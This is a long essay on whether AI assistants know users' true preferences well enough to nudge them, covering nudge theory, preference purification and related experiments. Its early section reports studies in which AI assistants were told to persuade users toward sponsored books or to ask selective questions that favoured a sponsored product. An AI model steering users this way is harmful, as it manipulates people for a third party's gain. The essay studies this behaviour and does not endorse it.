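# Do AI assistants know enough about users' true preferences to nudge them?

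## Nudges, AI assistants and the meanings of "true preference"

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a person's choice without removing any option or much changing its cost. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in *Nudge* (2008), and governments and companies have since nudged people on pensions, diet, electricity and medical care. AI assistants, conversational programs that answer people's requests and increasingly act for them, can nudge one user at a time. Whether they know enough to do it well is a harder question than it sounds, because the usual defence of nudging is that it leaves people better off by their own judgment. An assistant that nudges on that ground has to know what the user would judge to be better.

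### Better off, "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein open their book with an imaginary director of school catering, Carolyn, who discovers that rearranging the food can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as a quarter. The food has to be in some order, so Carolyn, whom they call a choice architect, can't avoid influencing what the children eat. She could try to stay neutral by offering what the children would choose on their own, but their choices depend on the order, so Thaler and Sunstein ask what the children's "true preferences" could be.

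Much of the evidence for nudging concerns defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. An earlier article by the same two authors, *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), cites a study of an American company pension plan in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent once new employees were enrolled automatically and could opt out. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports the same pattern at four companies. Six months after hire, between 25 and 43 percent of employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 percent when they had to opt out. Both groups were free to join or stay out. Some people keep the default because they put off the paperwork, and others because they take the default as advice.

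Libertarian paternalism is Thaler and Sunstein's name for using such effects to steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The obvious worry is who decides what is good for them. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure "better off" "as objectively as possible". Five years later, *Nudge* instead described a paternalistic policy as one that tries to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

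The moral case for the programme rests mostly on the clause "as judged by themselves", which is ambiguous. Sunstein himself lists some of the ambiguities in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017). The clause could refer to people's judgement before the nudge or after it. It could also refer to their actual judgement, including any ignorance and bias, or to the one they would make if they were fully informed and unbiased.

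### How an assistant nudges

An AI assistant is a choice architect, even if its makers don't think of it as one. When a user asks for a film recommendation, it has to name one film first and leave out thousands. It also chooses which question to ask before recommending anything, and when to send a reminder.

These levers differ in strength. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick one to keep. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books high, people chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. With an AI assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, they did so 26.8 percent of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. When the researchers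 told the assistant to persuade people, the rate rose to 61.2 percent. Order alone, which is Carolyn's tool, thus had little effect here, while description had a large one. Whether active persuasion still counts as a nudge is debatable, but it left every book on offer at the same price, and fewer than a quarter of the people exposed to it reported noticing any steering.

The same experiment shows that a nudge can easily pass the "as judged by themselves" test even when it had nothing to do with the chooser's good. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar to give up the book they had chosen. People whom the assistant had talked into a sponsored book kept it about as often as other participants kept theirs, although a lottery had decided which books the assistant would promote. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points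 in the persuasion groups.

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks, even when they answer honestly. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, showed this in a small simulation with invented shoppers. One buyer of headphones cares mostly about comfort, another mostly about a feature that the assistant never brings up. When the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, both truthfully answer "comfort" and get the same recommendation, which suits only the first buyer. Across 40 test cases, questions designed to leave out a rival product's main strength raised how often the sponsored product was chosen from 40 to 70 percent. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would gain from one product, changed no choices. The simulation shows that selective questions can influence choices, but it provides no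 evidence that shopping assistants use them this way.

Reminders are the least controversial kind of nudge. Sunstein gives the example of Luke, a heart patient who wants to take his medicines but forgets, and is very glad of his doctor's text messages. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, allows an AI system to make some options easier to notice and compare, provided the user can see that it is doing so and why, can turn it down or off, and has consented where the stakes are high.

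An employer, by contrast, sets a pension default once, for everybody, and prints it on a form. In their 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein recommend choosing the default by weighing costs and benefits across the workforce where possible. Otherwise, the employer can choose what most employees would pick if required to, make employees decide explicitly, or use the arrangement from which the fewest opt out. These methods are mostly based on how many employees a default suits, so a default can pass them and still hurt someone. Thaler and Sunstein accept that automatic enrolment may harm employees who are short of cash, but guess that the gains to the others are larger.

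An AI assistant can fit its nudges to the one person it is talking to. This is an advantage, since *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) finds that nudges are often better than mandates where people differ from one another. But showing that most people would benefit is no longer enough to justify a nudge. If the assistant is supposed to know this user, the fact that most users would be happier with more sleep is a weak reason to conclude that this user would be. An assistant also nudges many times a day, in words that change with the user and the conversation, so there is no fixed form for a colleague or regulator to review.

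### Should the assistant send the user to bed?

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to be in bed by eleven, but on most nights they watch videos until one. They rate these evenings highly when the assistant asks, then regret them in the morning. The assistant has a record of all this. At ten to eleven it can mention the time, suggest a short video instead of a long one, stop the next video from starting automatically, or do nothing and let it start. None of these takes an option away from the user. Should the assistant steer them to bed?

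That depends on which of the facts, if any, shows what the user truly prefers. "True preference" stands for whatever ranking of options is supposed to determine what would make a person better off by their own standards. The term has at least five meanings in use. The last is not strictly a preference, though it often serves the same purpose in the argument.

| Reading | What it means | What the bedtime story offers |
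|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | The ranking that a person's actual choices imply | Videos until one, on most nights |
| Stated preference | The ranking a person reports when asked | "In bed by eleven" |
| Purified preference | The ranking a person would act on if free of ignorance and reasoning errors | Nothing direct; someone has to work it out |
| Reflective preference | What a person, on reflection, wants to want or wants to be moved by | The morning regret, if it survives a calm second look |
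| Experienced well-being | How life actually feels | A good evening, and whatever the next day is like |

Revealed preference seems to favour leaving the user alone, since they could have gone to bed and did not. According to Beshears and colleagues, economists nearly always base their advice on revealed preferences. They think this is often sound: if a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, that preference is worth respecting. But they also list five conditions under which choices become a poor guide to a person's interests: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, lack of experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between now and later. A video that starts by itself at eleven at night involves a default and a trade-off between now and later, and arguably third-party marketing.

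The trade-off over time does the most damage, because it can make one person's choices contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues show this with a standard model of present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later. The model multiplies costs and benefits that arrive 0, 1, 2, … periods from now by the weights

1, βδ, βδ², …

where β below 1 produces the bias and δ is ordinary patience. They take β = ½ and δ = 1, so that anything not happening now counts for half, and consider an investment that costs 4 units and pays back 6 one period later. Their numbers fit the bedtime case well enough. Let breaking off the videos cost 4 units of enjoyment at eleven, and let waking up rested be worth 6. Seen from the afternoon, both lie in the future:

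−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, so bed is better.

At eleven the cost is immediate and only the benefit is still to come:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so the videos are better.

This user would accept a binding lock on the video app if the assistant offered it at four in the afternoon, but would refuse the same offer at eleven. (A lock that the user cannot undo is no longer a nudge, but it makes the conflict clear.) Both responses are choices, so the user has what the paper calls "two competing sets of revealed preferences". Someone has to decide which hour's choice counts, because the choices alone don't show which one should.

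**Stated preference** is what the user says they want. Beshears and colleagues include such reports among six kinds of evidence about people's real interests, and think none of the six is sufficient alone. In this case the user has made three reports: the request, the evening ratings and the morning regret. They conflict less than they seem to. A five-star rating doesn't compare the evening with an alternative, and a person can enjoy an evening thoroughly and still wish they had spent it asleep. Only the request and the regret compare staying up with going to bed, and both favour bed. An assistant that took the high ratings as a preference for staying up would be misreading them.

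**Purified preference** is the meaning that philosophers and welfare economists favour most, and the economist John Harsanyi gave it its classic form. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes a person's "manifest" preferences from their "true" ones. Manifest preferences are those the person's behaviour shows, including mistaken ones. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to be able to say that people sometimes want what is bad for them, judged only by their own standards.

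In the bedtime case, the user's purified preference depends on why they stay up. If they underrate the effects of lost sleep, their purified preference is to go to bed. If they understand those effects and still think two hours of freedom are worth a slow morning, it is to keep watching videos. The assistant can't tell from its records which is true. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden (2016) argues that *Nudge* identifies no particular error that overweight Americans make, but takes for granted that obesity is against their interests and concludes that an error must be causing it. An assistant that has absorbed the medical literature on sleep could make the same mistake about the user. Sugden also doubts that people have an error-free "inner rational agent" whose preferences could be consulted.

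A **reflective preference** is one that the actual person endorses, rather than one that a hypothetical chooser would have. Sugden also finds this meaning in *Nudge*, in a story about a dinner party. When Thaler's guests are spoiling their appetites with cashew nuts, he takes the bowl away and they thank him. They wanted not to be moved by the sight of the nuts. Sunstein describes such people as planners who are in conflict with themselves as "doers". As planners, they have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which of their own desires should win.

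The bedtime user seems to belong here, since they set the goal beforehand and are sorry afterwards. Yet Sugden suspects that this kind of self-criticism is rarer than nudgers suppose. He imagines a cake-eater who has resolved to eat less cake, breaks the resolution when in the mood, and sees that as flexibility rather than weakness. A user could see their bedtime the same way, even if they regret staying up. Sunstein replied with a quick online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent of whom agreed that they had some issue of self-control. But the question opened with a remark that many people have such an issue and a list of the usual examples, which makes agreement easy. People can also admit to a weakness for something without thinking that last night's videos were an instance of it. The dispute remains unsettled, and in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2017) stood by the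 charge that *Nudge* switches between the purified and the reflective meaning whenever convenient. The assistant, at least, can ask the user at a calm moment whether they see staying up as a lapse.

**Experienced well-being** is how a person's life feels as they live it, regardless of what they want. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, attributes the growing interest in such measures partly to problems with preferences: people mispredict how things will affect them, and their tastes change. For the bedtime user, the comparison is between two enjoyable hours and the following day, but the records cover only the enjoyment at one in the morning and the regret at seven. The user might be miserable until four in the afternoon or fine after coffee. If they are fine, this reading favours the videos, even though the user asked for help getting to bed and still wants it. Perhaps they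 want to be up in time for breakfast with a child, whether or not it makes the day more pleasant. Sunstein and Harsanyi both object to purely pleasure-based accounts because people care about things other than how they feel.

So the readings of "true preference" can disagree in almost any combination, and more data will not always resolve the disagreement, because they depend on different facts. The philosopher Angela Barnes thinks that writers on nudging have made this worse by confusing the question of which preferences, if satisfied, would make a person best off with the question of which preferences a nudge may aim at without being objectionably paternalistic or undermining the person's autonomy. In *Repudiated Preferences*, Barnes (2024) describes a schoolboy who likes tinkering with electronics and would have become an electrician. Effective nudges send him to university instead, and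 he ends up glad of it. He may be no worse off, but someone else has planned part of his life.

Barnes is writing about governments, and allows that we accept more of this from family and friends. An assistant is neither, but the distinction helps with the user's bedtime. A reminder at ten to eleven is based on the user's own request and is easy to dismiss, and the assistant can send it without a theory of what would make the user happiest. Quietly filling the late-evening list with duller videos needs a much stronger justification, because the assistant would be acting on its own conclusion about which of the five readings is right and what that reading implies, and nothing would prompt the user to correct it.

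### Four questions in one

Whether assistants know enough about users' true preferences to nudge them therefore depends both on data and on whether coherent true preferences exist. The user who would accept a lock at four and refuse it at eleven may have one settled ranking that present bias obscures, or may have two different rankings.

If people do have true preferences, can an AI assistant learn them? Developers are already working on this. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions with software. The paper acknowledges that AI systems tend to phrase subjective judgements as if they were authoritative. Sunstein himself now has hopes for "choice engines", AI systems that recommend options to correct for people's biases and lack of information.

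Learning a user's preferences may also change them. Sunstein imagines Mary, who prefers a cheap health plan with thin coverage if her employer enrols her in it, but prefers an expensive plan with generous coverage if her employer enrols her in that instead. She will call herself better off either way, and Sunstein concedes that the "as judged by themselves" test cannot then settle which plan is better, though it still rules out plans she would end up disliking. An assistant that talks to someone every day has far more opportunity to produce such preferences than an employer with one form. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a philosophical paper on generative AI and personal identity, asks whether an assistant should preserve the preferences it finds or encourage "legitimate" changes in them, and what would make a change legitimate.

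The last question is whether acting on them helps. An assistant might correctly infer the bedtime user's preference and still do no good, because the user ignores the reminder or goes to bed and lies awake. Researchers can partly test this without settling the other three questions, by comparing people who get personalised advice with people who don't. The choice of measure matters a good deal. In the book experiment, people who shopped with an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that their chosen book would suit them and no more likely to expect to read it.

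## Whether people have coherent preferences beneath inconsistent choices

Suppose a user would accept a lock on the video app at four in the afternoon but refuse it at eleven. These two choices cannot both express one fixed ranking. Many economists who defend nudging assume that the user has such a ranking anyway, and that something interferes with it at one of the two hours. Anyone who hopes that an assistant with enough data will eventually find out what its user really wants makes the same assumption. If they are wrong, there is no underlying ranking for the assistant to discover, however much it knows about the user.

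### Two prices for one mug

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) begins its criticism of the idea that people have coherent preferences beneath inconsistent choices with a coffee mug experiment, published by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in 1990. Students were randomly assigned to two groups. One group chose between a mug and a sum of money, for each of a list of sums. The other group was given the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back at each of the same prices. Both groups therefore had the same options, to leave with a mug or with the money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that losses weigh more heavily on people than gains of the same size, and only the sellers thought of the mug as something to lose.

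Hearing that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of the two prices seems wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found a similar pattern in 1998, when they offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. How hungry someone is on one afternoon has little to do with how hungry they will be a week later. Here too the choices conflict, and we can't tell from the conflict alone whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right snack.

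Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling preferences they already had. On this view, the students had no price for the mug in their heads, and two ways of asking produced two prices. Preference reversal also supports this view. Researchers can find out which of two options a person prefers by offering a choice between them or by asking how much money each is worth. For some pairs, the two methods regularly give opposite rankings, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

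### The case against an inner rational agent

From findings like these, Infante and colleagues build an argument with four steps:

1. People's choices vary with features of the situation that seem to have no bearing on their interests.
2. Behavioural economists call this variation error, and define a person's interests by what the person would choose without error.
3. The definition yields a single ranking only if error-free choices would not vary with the situation. It therefore assumes that each person has a capacity for reasoning that would produce a complete and stable ranking.
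4. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives a reason to believe in that capacity.

Hardly anyone disputes that choices vary. To support their charge about "error", Infante and colleagues can cite *Nudge*, where Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as decisions people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. What a person would prefer under those conditions is the purified preference in the bedtime case. Infante and colleagues call the imagined chooser who holds it the inner rational agent, a phrase that refers only to an assumed capacity, not to a literal person inside us.

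Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example shows why nudgers need to assume that people have coherent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. Carolyn, the catering director, can't go by what the children would choose on their own, because that depends on where she puts the food, so she is meant to make them best off by their own judgement. But if their judgement also depends on the arrangement, whichever food she puts in front is better for them, and the advice to make them best off gives her no reason to choose one arrangement over another. The advice helps her only if the children's error-free judgement stays the same when the food moves, and Infante and colleagues object that Thaler and Sunstein never defend this assumption.

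Psychology offers little support for the idea that people have coherent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. The standard explanation of why display affects choice is that people pay more attention to what is in front of them, so its good points count for more. That explanation gives no reason to treat any one distribution of attention as correct. Some economists appeal to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slow, reflective "System 2", and treat System 2 as the rational agent. But on that theory System 2 evolved later, as an addition to the automatic processes, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect an addition to be able to run a person's life on its own. It may mostly help when the automatic processes run into difficulty. Kahneman, who popularised the two systems, had also pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation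 as much as lapses do.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

A defender of nudging might answer that this psychology doesn't matter, because we can ask what a flawless reasoner would choose even if nobody has one inside them.

Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary customer, chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter, and would pay slightly extra for his choice in either case. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of everything ever published. He is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his feelings. Infante and colleagues ask whether the position of the cake would make any difference to him.

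Infante and colleagues think it could, and give two arguments. The first comes from the economist Michael Bacharach. Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". If so, "the cake at the back" is a different option, and he can turn it down without contradicting himself. Decision theory has no rule about which descriptions refer to the same thing. This argument is the weaker of the two, as they partly concede, because most people would agree on reflection that a cake's place on the counter is no reason to eat it.

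In their other argument, Infante and colleagues grant that position is irrelevant. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and further facts may not settle that. If they don't, he has no overall judgement in favour of either, so there is nothing for his self-control to enforce. He still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and Infante and colleagues argue that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning if he goes along with that feeling. His choices can therefore change with the display without his making a mistake, and so can Joe's.

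If rationality required a ranking of every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by inventing a preference, arbitrarily if necessary. Joe doesn't already have that invented preference. A gap also need not make anyone lose money. In the "money pump", a familiar argument for coherence, a person with circular preferences pays a small fee for each of several swaps and ends up with what they had at the start. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never swaps anything is safe from this, even though no ranking of the options explains what they keep.

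The thought experiment assumes that the facts don't settle the relative value of cake and fruit. For a customer with severe diabetes, they might. The argument therefore shows that inconsistent choices don't prove a mistake, which seriously weakens any case that infers mistakes from inconsistency, but it doesn't show how often people's values fail to settle a choice. It also applies to AI assistants, because SuperReasoner has most of the abilities people hope to get from one, such as wide knowledge, perfect memory and unfailing attention. If a user's own values don't settle a trade-off, giving the user these abilities wouldn't settle it.

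### Regret in front of the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we can say what a person really prefers without assuming that they have an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman would conclude from these facts about the actual Joe that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, so he really prefers the fruit. Hausman doesn't think that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, only that preferences are often good evidence of it.

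Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by filling in the rest of Joe's character. Like Sugden's cake-eater, their Joe doesn't think every resolution has to be kept, and he consistently believes that small pleasures matter too. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, these beliefs lead him to choose it. Later, when he is no longer hungry and sees his waistline in a mirror, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he would have regretted that in the cafeteria. Treating his regret at the mirror as proof that the cake was a mistake assumes that he weighs things correctly there and incorrectly at the counter. Asking him which of the two is his true self won't necessarily help, because his answer may depend on whether he is at the counter or the mirror.

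Critics of nudging often object that purified preferences are hard to discover. Infante and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is no general reason to expect such preferences to exist.

Their reply works well when the evidence is a single regret, but less well when it is a pattern. They describe a man whose judgement splits evenly between two places. But suppose Joe favours fruit when he looks in the mirror, at the doctor's, on his way to lunch and in the queue, and favours cake only during the minute he spends in front of it. It would be strange to give his judgement in that minute as much weight as his judgement in all the other situations. Infante and colleagues could fairly say that counting situations is itself a judgement about what matters. But Joe can hear the count and agree or disagree with it, and if he agrees wherever he is, his agreement supports the claim that he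 prefers fruit better than an economist's opinion would.

The bedtime user's morning regret is open to the same doubt as Joe's at the mirror. At seven o'clock the pleasure is over and the alarm has just gone off, so the user is thinking mainly of the downside.

### Coherence without the hidden reasoner

Defenders of purification can also do without an inner agent by defining rationality as coherence rather than good reasoning. On this definition, which philosophers call structural rationality, a person is rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came about. Someone who intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit and still intends to choose the cake has attitudes that don't fit. Purified preferences would then be the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent and otherwise as close as possible to their present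 ones. This sets a standard for preferences without assuming anything about what is already in a person's head. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, though a critic of purification, finds it more plausible to treat purified preferences this way, as preferences people ought to have.

People can often become coherent in more than one way. The cake-eater could give up either the cake or the intention to stay healthy. Each is a single change, and neither is obviously closer to how the person is now. A defender could reasonably favor health because nearly everyone agrees that it is usually good for people, but that reason comes from general opinion rather than from the cake-eater.

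Thoma (2026) turns this into a general objection in *The precision fallacy*. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that there is one particular set each person ought to have, and the fallacy of the title is to think that it does. One of Thoma's examples is a choice between three flats for someone who wants space, a short commute and nature nearby.

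| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose the flat-hunter compares the flats two at a time and picks the one with more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so the preferences form a cycle. To break it, the flat-hunter has to decide more exactly how much floor space a shorter commute is worth, and perhaps nothing they have ever wanted determines the answer.

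Such a person isn't indifferent between C and D. If they were, a flat in D's building with one more square metre would be clearly better than C. But there may be a range of larger sizes over which they still couldn't say which flat was better. Thoma finds similar gaps in vague wishes, such as for a "tasteful" flat, and in people's attitudes to risk.

If a gap in someone's preferences makes them waver between two flats, and they lose nothing by wavering, they aren't acting against their own interests. An adviser who decides that they truly prefer one flat and steers them to it is correcting something that wasn't wrong. Thoma suspects that advisers fill such gaps with their own values: writers on nudging tend to presume that people really want the healthier option, while some economists who "debias" risky choices presume that people really want to be neutral about risk.

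The same temptation arises with AI assistants, since a ranked list of flats looks equally definite whether the user's wishes determine the order or the software has filled in missing weights. Infante and colleagues do not object to filling in such gaps. They compare it to a study of unemployment whose model gives every job-seeker one home address. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the researchers make a more or less arbitrary decision, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation. An adviser may tidy up a client's conflicting answers in the same way to have something to work with, provided nobody presents the tidied version as what the client had wanted all along.

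### True preferences that move, and an impossibility result

Perhaps true preferences do not have to stay fixed. Some apparent inconsistencies disappear once the options are described properly. For example, a restaurant's decor can change the experience of a meal, so someone who orders differently in different restaurants may be choosing between different things. Oliver goes further in *On choice inconsistency*, arguing that people may see neither of two conflicting choices as wrong, and that economists who blame such conflicts on error are committing an "error error". Sugden gives up preferences as the standard and asks instead what opportunities people have.

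*Permissible preference purification* (2023) accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but keeps them as the standard and proposes that economists establish the source of each context-dependent choice before correcting it. For example, a display might lead two customers to take the cake, one because a pillar hid the fruit and the other because, having seen both, they found that the cake looked good up close. Only the first customer, who missed an option, has an obvious reason to want to change the choice.

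The drawback of allowing true preferences to change becomes clearer when the assumptions are written as axioms. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics: an impossibility result* lists four. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) formalise them in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, and they amount to the following.

| Axiom | What it requires | Applied to Joe, who takes whatever is in front |
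|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option is better for a person only if they would choose it in at least one context, and certainly if they would choose it in every context | Either cake or fruit could be better |
| Behavioural context-independence | The person chooses the same way in every context | False |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context | Whichever is better stays better when the food moves |
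| Consumer sovereignty | What is better for the person in each context is what they choose there | Cake is better when cake is in front, and fruit when fruit is |

The axioms are compatible when a person's choices never vary. If Joe took the fruit wherever it stood, normative individualism would make fruit better for him in every context, and the other two principles about his welfare would hold as well. Once his choices vary, consumer sovereignty implies a different ranking for each display, which normative context-independence rules out, so a theorist has to drop one of the two. Those who want to purify preferences drop consumer sovereignty, but the remaining axioms imply only that Joe's ranking is fixed, not whether cake or fruit is at the top.

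The paper concludes that it "might be impossible" to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. The axioms rule out any method that derives one stable ranking from varying choices without a further assumption about which choices are errors. Joe could still have a true preference, and somebody could discover it in a particular case by finding out what went wrong.

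Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare the problem to voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. If we treat Joe in each situation as a separate voter, combining his rankings raises the same problem. Counting the flats' advantages, for example, amounts to a majority vote among size, commute and nature, and that vote has no winner. But voting works well enough when voters mostly agree, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev allow that one person's conflicting choices may be easier to combine when the conflict is slight. This supports giving weight to lopsided patterns, as with the Joe who wants cake for one minute a day.

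### When people call their own choices mistakes

The dispute so far has been about whether theorists may call people's inconsistent choices mistakes. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) let people decide for themselves whether their choices were mistakes, in a laboratory experiment with lotteries that paid up to $30.

Nielsen and Rehbeck began by explaining six rules of consistent choice, using coloured circles instead of formulas. Transitivity requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C still picks A when C is unavailable. Dominance requires people to choose a lottery if, for every prize level, it offers a better chance of winning at least that much. A fourth rule requires them to make the same choice when they face the same pair again. The last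 two, independence and branch independence, require people to ignore any part that two lotteries share. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted to let it determine the relevant choice or to choose themselves, and their answers could affect their pay. To catch people who would agree to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in reversed rules, such as one that would select C over A for a person who preferred A to B and B to C.

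Participants adopted the real rules about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent of the time. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 60 percent adopted all six real rules. Participants then chose between lotteries that made the rules easy to break, and those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. At the end, the researchers showed participants the conflicts between their rules and their choices, and let them change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both or leave things as they were. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 percent and left just over a third unresolved.

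People therefore often regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes, which is evidence against the claim that they always stand by both. It is less clear that their revised choices reveal a preference they already had. Nielsen and Rehbeck take as their motto a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage, who said he had corrected an error when he reversed one of his own preferences. The story behind the remark shows why it is hard to tell whether he already had the revised preference.

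The economist Maurice Allais had asked Savage to imagine two choices:

- **First choice:** either $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- **Second choice:** either an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million.

Savage, like many people, preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance at $2.5 million in the second. These preferences conflict, which is easier to see if each choice is treated as a draw from 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same amount whichever option one takes, $500,000 in the first and nothing in the second. Only the other 11 tickets matter, and in both choices they offer either $500,000 for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. When Savage considered those 11 tickets alone, he preferred the certain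 $500,000, so he changed his second choice to match.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage revising one of his conflicting choices, but they point out that he did so by considering a third choice and relying on it because he felt surer about it. A different line of thought might have led him to keep the second choice and change the first. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which resolution better reflects a person's attitude to risk. So a person who revises a choice has recognised that the two conflict, but may have formed a preference between the resolutions only then. Nielsen and Rehbeck are agnostic about where the mistakes come from, and allow that people may just like their choices to obey logical principles. In a shorter online experiment, they found that people who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise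 their choices to fit the principles. Perhaps those people had made more careless errors, or perhaps they were more willing to accept a rule that a researcher showed them.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine narrowed the finding in a 2026 replication, *Reconsidering mistakes*. They reanalysed the original experiment and ran a new one with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They found no evidence that people do so for independence, the rule Savage broke.

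They found none for dominance either, which is a reason for caution, because choosing a lottery with worse chances at every level is about as plain a mistake as anyone can make with money. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who declines to revise a choice has not necessarily endorsed it. The evidence is also thin, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether such violations are mistakes or intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants also compared small sums of money and did not have to weigh health against pleasure, where the critics think people are most likely to lack settled values.

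### Which choices have a settled preference behind them

The critique is weakest where one option is better by a measure that doesn't depend on how the person weighs competing considerations, as Infante and colleagues acknowledge. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less, so an assistant can point out the cheaper tariff without a theory of their inner selves. Mistakes of fact are nearly as easy to handle. If a user rents a flat believing the commute takes twenty minutes when it takes fifty, the assistant can correct the mistake and let the user reconsider.

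People who violate transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives often wish they hadn't, so an assistant helps them by pointing out the conflict between their choices. But the conflict doesn't show which of the choices they should change.

The critique is strongest where people trade off things they care about, such as cake against health or floor space against commuting time, and have made no mistake about the facts. For these cases, an article published by the London School of Economics proposes that economists should not treat any one of a person's inconsistent choices as wrong unless they have specific grounds for suspecting a mistake, such as a false belief. This presumption is sensible, and assistants have reason to adopt it too, because a system that treats every inconsistency as an error will keep steering people away from choices that were fine.

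Even then, people's preferences are seldom completely incoherent. Someone who can't rank flats C, D and E may still consistently prefer any of them to a damp basement two hours from work. Their preferences rule out most of the market and leave only a few flats unranked. An assistant can therefore be right that they don't want the basement, even if they have no preference among the remaining flats for it to discover.

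Failures of self-control are harder to classify. Infante and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two systems in conflict, though they resist applying that model to everyday inconsistencies. Unlike Joe, such a person may reject the habit even while giving in to it. An assistant could ask the bedtime user, at eleven at night with a video playing, whether staying up is worth it. If the user answers that they ought to be in bed, their judgement is the same at four, at eleven and at seven the next morning, and only their behaviour departs from it. If they answer that tonight is worth it, and at seven say that it wasn't, they are in Joe's position, and no record of their past evenings will show which judgement is right.

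## What a nudger must know, and the case that AI can know it

Suppose the bedtime user does have a settled preference for going to bed at eleven. Anyone who wants to nudge them still has to find this out, then work out how much help they need and how they will react to it. Critics of nudging argue that outsiders rarely have such information about individuals. This objection, called the knowledge problem, grew out of an older argument about whether governments could plan an economy.

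### Hayek's planner

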